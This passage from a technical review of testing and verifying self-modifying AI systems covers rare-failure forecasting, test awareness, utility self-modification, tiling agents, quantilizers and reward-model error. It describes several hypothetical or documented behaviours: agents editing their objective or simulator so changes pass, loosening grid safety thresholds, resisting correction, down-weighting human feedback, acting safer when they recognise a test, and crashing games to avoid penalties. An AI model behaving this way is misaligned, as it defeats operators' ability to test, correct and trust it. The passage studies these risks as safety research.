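The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that reliably recognises harm. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. For one request, Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but a simple rewording raised the chance to 19 percent.

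### Stress testing and staged simulation

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for failures. The program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as storms and equipment faults, and receives a reward for causing a failure, minus a penalty for using improbable disturbances. It therefore looks for the most likely route to failure. This method finds faults efficiently, but it does not measure how often they cause failures, and routes to failure may exist even if the search finds none.

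Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

Staged simulation searches for severe cases and estimates their probability. Suppose 10 percent of simulated months push the grid's busiest line above 80 percent of its capacity. The operators restart from those months with small changes and find that 10 percent of the new ones exceed 90 percent of capacity. They restart from these, and 10 percent end in a collapse. The probability of a collapse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, and each stage needed only enough trials to estimate a probability of one in ten. The method assumes that a collapse develops through visible near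 misses, so it cannot guide the search toward a software fault that strikes without warning on a calm day.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this idea to twelve language models, looking for prompts that caused extremely long answers and, on ten of the models, endless repetition. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' weights. They generated the prompts from random numbers, so the probabilities apply to those artificial prompts, and they state that they are not estimating how often these behaviours occur in real use.

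### Extrapolation from the largest observations

Extreme value theory is the mathematics of record highs, such as the worst flood in a thousand years. Analysts can often use it to extrapolate from the largest observations, because the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. Suppose the grid's busiest line exceeds 80 percent of capacity in one month out of 100 and 85 percent in one month out of 1,000. If every further factor of ten adds another 5 points, the line reaches full capacity in one month out of a million. If every further factor of ten adds 7.5 points instead, the line reaches full capacity in one month out of 100,000.

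Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this approach to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. For each query they estimated the probability p that the model would produce a given harmful output, even if it normally refused. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

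Here Q(n) is the score that one query in n reaches, and a and b are the fitted constants. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query among a much larger number.

In the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst case. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

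To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead used a sampling method to estimate the probability of any answer that the judge labels harmful. They also used 30 percent of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, with good results.

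Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source. A line fitted to ten points also cannot be used to detect a second failure mechanism that takes over further out in the tail, such as a protection system that fails only when several power lines overload at once.

### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a candidate before testing it, perhaps from a code review or a mathematical proof about part of the program. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without inventing a full probability distribution. They state only the beliefs they can justify, then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

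Suppose the engineers are 90 percent confident that an edit cannot cause a collapse at all, and have no opinion about its failure rate p if it can. After n clean trials, the probability of a collapse in the next trial is

0.1 · p · (1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − p)ⁿ)

The worst value of p is about 1/n, because a much larger p would almost certainly have made the edit fail already, and a much smaller one does little harm. At that value, the whole expression is about 0.04/n. Getting it below 0.02 percent takes about 200 clean trials, or about 1,400 if the engineers are only 50 percent confident.

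These figures are averages over the engineers' uncertainty, so they support a weaker claim than a 95 percent limit does. Most of the saving comes from the engineers' 90 percent judgement, which the trials do not check. The engineers need a record of how often such judgements have been right, and there may be none for a system that writes its own edits in an unfamiliar style. They also cannot carry over their confidence in the incumbent, because the edit may have changed the part that justified it.

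### When conditions change after the edit

All these estimates apply only to the conditions tested. If a test covers the right conditions in the wrong proportions, the operators can correct for this by running more trials. For example, if they believe that no type of month will become more than three times as common as in the test, the failure rate can be at most three times as high, so they need 45,000 clean trials instead of 15,000. This correction doesn't work for conditions that the test left out completely, and an edit can itself create such conditions, as the offer of cheap power at night would.

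In OpenAI's simulations, old conversations were a fairly good guide to new ones. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But all the models in the study belonged to one series and did similar work. The researchers warn that the results don't show what would happen after a sudden change in what a model can do, which is the kind of change a self-improving system is meant to produce.

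Operators can limit the damage from outdated evidence by deciding in advance when it expires. Zhao proposes that every reliability claim name the software version, the conditions of use and the changes that require a new assessment, with light monitoring between full tests. Monitoring catches a gradual rise in outages, but it detects a collapse too late unless near misses increase first.

### When a system can recognise a test

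Unlike a simulated ice storm, a capable AI model may notice that it is in a simulator and behave more carefully there. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own earlier runs came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

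In alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. The ability to recognise a test does not prove that a model acts on it, but a monitor judged that this awareness sometimes affected what the model did.

Suppose a controller behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 percent of them. Only 150 of 15,000 clean trials then provide evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use is therefore 2 percent rather than 0.02 percent, and the upper limit on its tail loss is 5,000. Adding more trials of the same kind would lower these limits very slowly. Importance sampling could make matters worse, because a long series of ice storms helps the controller recognise that it is being tested.

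More realistic tests do help. In the simulated deployments, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. The hardest part is imitating the outside world when a model can run programs and edit files. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the responses of these tools. When that model had no extra information, its simulated runs fooled a GPT-5.4 judge 11.6 percent of the time. When it had the original record, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance. A more capable model might still spot differences that this judge missed, so operators would have to repeat the comparison with a judge at least as capable as each new candidate.

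## When the system can change its objective or its tests

A controller that recognises a test can behave well during the test and then stop. If a controller can edit its own software, it may be able to pass more easily by changing λ, the loss measure or the evaluator, since these are software too.

With λ at 0.05 and q at 1 percent, edit A scores −2 and edit C scores 3, so the grid's controller installs C. If it first set λ to zero, A would score 8 and become the best option. Whether the controller has a reason to change λ depends on which version of the objective it uses to judge the change.

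### Judging the future by the present objective

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this question in a mathematical model. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It values a plan by the expected sum

u(h₁) + γ · u(h₂) + γ² · u(h₃) + …

where h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

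An agent that scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step can reach the highest possible total by switching to a function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that earns a reward for making legal moves and winning. It finds a bug in the text interface that lets it reset its own utility function with a command. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. A grid controller of this kind would set λ to zero, because it would then score 8 instead of 3.

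Setting λ to zero is no longer attractive if the agent scores the whole future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how the edit will change its behaviour. A successor with λ at zero would install A, which scores −2 under the present objective. The edit therefore scores 5 units lower than keeping λ and installing C.

An agent that uses its present utility function to judge edits to its own code must also correctly predict how each edit will change its later actions. If it assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever the edit, every edit appears to have no consequences, and it has no reason to avoid one that deletes a safety check.

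Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the effects of its edits and evaluates the future with its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that never changes its utility function, but according to Everitt and colleagues, its result shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They prove that essentially all optimal policies do, apart from harmless edits such as one that lets the agent make the same decisions faster.

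The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result and the kinds of agent that violate them:

- The agent plans with a model of the world and scores predicted futures with its current utility function. Model-free agents, which learn the value of actions directly from experience, do not.
- The agent can predict how an edit will affect its later behaviour. Q-learning, a common method, violates this because it values each action as if the best actions will always follow.
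- The utility function does not itself favour self-modification. A function learned from data might.

The model also assumes that the agent's edits to itself do not affect what it observes. An edit to the grid's logging code that hides a faulty sensor violates this assumption. The theorem does not cover a tail penalty either, because it assumes a discounted sum of utilities. A system that recalculates CVaR can have a reason, even under its current objective, to restrict its own later choices.

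An agent that protects its objective also protects any mistakes in it. Suppose the operators set λ to zero by accident and later want to raise it to 0.05. After the change, the controller would install C instead of A. Under its present objective, C scores 4 and A scores 8, so it has a reason to resist the correction.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a safe self-modifying system must stay "teachable", meaning that it can still learn from human correction after any series of permitted edits. A system could lose this ability without openly refusing correction. For example, a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually edit its learning code to give the corrections less weight. It would still pass its usual tests, but each correction would change it less.

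In a small experiment, they trained one classifier within a fixed budget and let another continue to 2.4 times that budget. The two had similar accuracy, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. Applying the same correction to both raised accuracy on held-out correction data by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The reported spread was more than 0.3 points for each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

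### Trusting a successor

Everitt's result requires an agent to predict what it will do after an edit. This is difficult if the edit produces a more capable successor, because a controller that could predict its successor's every command would have little need for the successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the future self as just another part of the environment, with no guarantee that it will serve the present agent's goals.

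Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a precise version of this in 2013, called the tiling agents problem. Suppose the controller acts only when it can prove that a command is safe, and must decide whether to install a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future commands one by one, because they will depend on situations that have not yet arisen. It needs a general guarantee that any command the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

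A controller cannot prove that all its successor's proofs are correct if both use the same consistent axioms. This follows from Löb's theorem, which applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. If P is the false statement that 1 equals 2, a system that could prove that conditional would also prove that 1 equals 2. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all proofs from its axioms are correct, whether it or its successor produces them.

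The controller can trust a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each produces an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. The paper also suggests the simpler solution of restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite.

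*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own statements in this way, and proposes two logics that remain consistent.

A statistical gate avoids the obstacle because it tests the successor's behavior and doesn't require a proof that its reasoning is sound. However, the evidence from these tests covers only the conditions tested.

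### The protected verification layer

The acceptance gate of Wu and colleagues depends on barring the system from modifying the verification layer, which consists of the evaluator, access to the test data, the acceptance test's code and the record of the error budget. The system may still modify its model, its training procedure and its task code. A certificate covers only the scoring rule that the gate used. If operators want to lower λ from 0.05 to 0.02, they need a separate argument that the new rule is valid, and they cannot use the change to reset the error budget.

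Without such a boundary, the acceptance test offers little protection. Wang and colleagues write that if an agent can loosen or delete the test, the test becomes "another object of optimization". They suggest enforcing the boundary with measures such as hardware restrictions, monitors the agent cannot alter and approval by an outside system, and note that each has limits.

The boundary also limits how far the system can improve itself. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself, a system with a protected layer cannot repair its own tests. If the simulator contains no ice storms, the controller can keep getting better at running the grid in other conditions, but it won't be tested on ice storms until someone adds them to the simulator. This can leave a lot of work to people, as it did in the kitchen-robot experiment.

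A system can also game a test without changing it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, recounts a documented case of programs that learned to play video games and lost points for being "killed". Some of them learned to crash the game when they were about to lose, using a complicated series of actions that human players would have been unlikely to find. A crashed game never reached a defeat, so the programs avoided the penalty without changing it. The designers could have counted a crash as a defeat, but only if they had thought of it or seen it happen.

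### Competence under a wrong objective

The video-game programs harmed only a score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to identify the conditions under which a wrong objective leads to disaster. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In their model, a reward between −1 and 1 for each outcome represents the designer's true preferences. The agent knows its environment but maximises a proxy, a reward function that contains only limited information about those preferences.

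They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true reward achievable by choosing the agent's behaviour without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the expected true reward from a fully informed agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences, where that function is the one that does best on average. A superintelligent robot that pursued a random pattern in its camera images might rearrange the world to produce it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V₀ and a level slightly above V̄.

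Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain for average performance to reach V†:

I ≥ (1/p) · [V† · log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) · log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))]

I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. p measures how reliably a capable agent could deliberately bring about one particular outcome, the most attainable one, averaged over possible environments.

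With V† at 0.5 and b at 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Choosing the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion such choices. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement could be far larger. For an agent that maintains software, an outcome includes every future request, test result and log entry. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives in case some are unattainable.

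The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad tells the agent nothing about the next. A second version allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. Operators can nearly always keep a grid running roughly as it does today, even though they could not bring about one exact sequence of events. If all such outcomes belong to one group, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits. Marklund and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that every outcome within a group is equally attainable. The theorem therefore describes one way an imperfect objective could lead to catastrophe, but it does not show that every capable agent with such an objective will cause one.

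The main example is a coding agent for an energy grid that is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A highly capable agent could loosen the thresholds to prevent these shutdowns, then modify the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count would fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid as safe as before, and one that acted at random would probably never get a change accepted.

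A higher λ can make this worse because it penalises measured tail loss more heavily, which can increase the system's gain from removing a protection. Suppose edit C's local outages are protective shutdowns, and the operators' loss measure includes the outages but does not include the collapses they prevent. Disabling the shutdowns removes a measured expected loss of 1 and a measured tail loss of 20, so C's score rises by 1 + 20λ, which is 2 units at λ = 0.05 and 5 units at λ = 0.2.

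The designer can correct any mistake after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible mistakes to exclude in advance. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, or limiting how hard it optimises. They prove that, under a mild condition, an agent optimising a proxy with very little information about the true reward can still improve on V₀ if it stays close enough to harmless default behaviour. The proof does not show how close the agent should stay in practice.

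### Heavy-tailed errors and a fixed penalty

Developers of language models already use restraint of this kind. When they train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, which imitates human judgments, they usually maximise

E[U] − β · KL

U is the score and β is a fixed weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they are the same. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the KL penalty protects against errors in the score. They write U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

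The answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this chance is 1/t². Training could raise it to 10/t, which adds roughly 10 or more to the average score. The cost in KL is about

(10/t) · ln(10t)

This is 0.09 when t is 1,000 and 0.00016 when t is a million. The model can therefore raise its average score by 10 points with almost no penalty by producing one extremely overrated output in every 100,000, while the true value of its outputs hardly changes. The same method works for a gain of any size, so a larger β does not prevent it.

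If the chance of an error above t falls like e^(−t) instead, the same gain requires about 10 units of KL, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and light-tailed, as here, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided the true value is unbounded and also light-tailed.

In the grid, a faulty fuel meter might occasionally record a false saving of a million units. A controller that triggered this fault once in 100,000 hours would appear to save an extra 10 units an hour on average, even if it behaved normally the rest of the time. Measuring tail loss would not reveal the problem, because the error inflates the gain.

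Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but the highest-scoring ones were so improbable that producing them in 1 percent of outputs would require about 13 units of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and future reward models may behave differently. Even with heavy tails, the outcome also depends on how training proceeds.

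One remedy is to cap the score of each output, so that an extreme error earns no more than the cap. Capping only the average score does not help, because the model can still reach the capped average through a few extreme errors while the penalty pushes its other outputs back towards those of the original model.

### Quantilizers

An optimiser that always takes the highest-scoring option will find the worst errors in the score. To avoid this, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution P, such as the edits that the grid's engineers might write. It ranks these by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition that also covers ties.

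Within the top fraction, the quantilizer multiplies the base probability of each option by 1/q. All other options get a probability of zero. If Q(x) is the probability that it chooses option x, then

Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q

Let h(x) be the harm from option x, which is zero or more. Multiplying by h(x) and adding over all options gives

E_Q[h] ≤ E_P[h]/q

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random choice from the base distribution. This bound holds for any h, including harms the operators never thought of and the score ignores. CVaR's adversary has the same limit of 1/q, so the quantilizer's expected harm also cannot exceed the CVaR of harm under the base distribution.

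Suppose one in 10,000 of the engineers' possible edits loosens the shutdown thresholds and leads to a loss of 5,000 units, and no other edit does serious harm. The expected harm of a random edit is 0.5 units. If the score ranks the dangerous edits highest, a maximiser always installs one. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent installs one in at most 1 in 1,000 choices on average, so its expected harm is at most 5 units per choice.

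The protection costs gain, because the quantilizer settles for an average option from the top fraction. Suppose the other edits have normally distributed gains with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the score measures these gains correctly:

| q | Average gain | Limit on expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 5 | 5.3 |
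| 1% | 13.0 | 50 | −37 |

Mild selection is the best of these settings. Moving from 10 to 1 percent adds 2.7 units of gain but raises the limit on harm by 45. The operators can use the bound without knowing h, but they need a rough estimate of the base distribution's average harm to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar method to agents with unreliable rewards but does not settle when an agent could safely set such a threshold for itself.

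Heavy-tailed errors reduce the benefit of a small q. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score cutoff eventually leaves the selected options with an average true value no better than the base distribution's, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. As q shrinks, the extra gain disappears while the upper bound on harm keeps rising.

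The bound depends on the base distribution. If the AI system proposes the edits in it, their average harm may be unknown. With engineers' edits, the system will rarely find anything that engineers would not have written. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If a disaster requires two particular edits in a row, choosing each separately with q at 10 percent could make the disaster up to 100 times as likely as under the base distribution.

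A quantilizer could also stop being one by editing its own selection rule. An edit that replaced the random choice among top-scoring edits with a maximiser would probably have a very high expected score. If one in 10,000 base edits did this, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent could choose such an edit once in 100 decisions. The selection rule therefore also belongs in the verification layer.

### Would a capable system want to improve itself?

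Most accounts of recursive self-improvement assume that a capable system would want more capability, because this helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that many systems would have reason not to improve themselves. A person who builds a more capable AI risks creating something that has different goals and that they cannot control, and an AI that builds a more capable version of itself takes the same risk.

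Training a successor on the same objective as the original does not remove this risk. In Salib's example, an AI is rewarded for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal, which is how it made them. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor is a failure by the original AI's standard, and it competes with the original for metal.

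Learning systems do pick up such unintended goals. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned a reward for opening chests in an environment with more chests than keys. Researchers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to make an improved version share their goals. A system at roughly human level would therefore want to wait, which would give people more time to solve the same problem. Salib also thinks such systems might cooperate to resist improvement more easily than competing companies do, perhaps by showing each other their code.

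However, a system may recognise a risk and still have reason to accept it. If a change of goals is as bad for the system as ruin, the stopping rule for a risk-neutral agent applies, and the system would accept an improvement that triples what it can achieve as long as the chance that its goals will change is below 67 percent. The system may also have little to lose by accepting because, as Salib acknowledges, developers tend to retire older models when better ones arrive.

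Some improvements also carry much less risk to the system's goals. Faster processors can run the same program, and a mathematical proof can show that a faster algorithm gives the same results. Salib grants that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but argues that building it would take visible action in the world and that very fast thinking could produce new goals. A system could also try small changes and keep a backup. Replying to online commenters, Salib objects that once a system's goals had changed, it would want to keep the new ones and would not restore the backup. An outside operator or an unmodified copy might still restore it.

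Critics add that some goals are easier to preserve than others. A system whose only goal is to maximise a simple count may be able to check that its successor has the same goal, but a system whose goal is human welfare would find this much harder because it could not write that goal down completely. The risk of changed goals might then hold back the systems people would most want to succeed, while systems with simple and dangerous goals went ahead with self-improvement. Salib's argument partly addresses this, because even a simple goal is hard to check if a neural network has learned it and nobody can find it among billions of weights.

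A successor can copy λ and q from the grid's objective exactly, and anyone can check that it has. But if the objective relies on a neural network to identify damage, the successor may identify it differently and apply the same penalty to the wrong losses.
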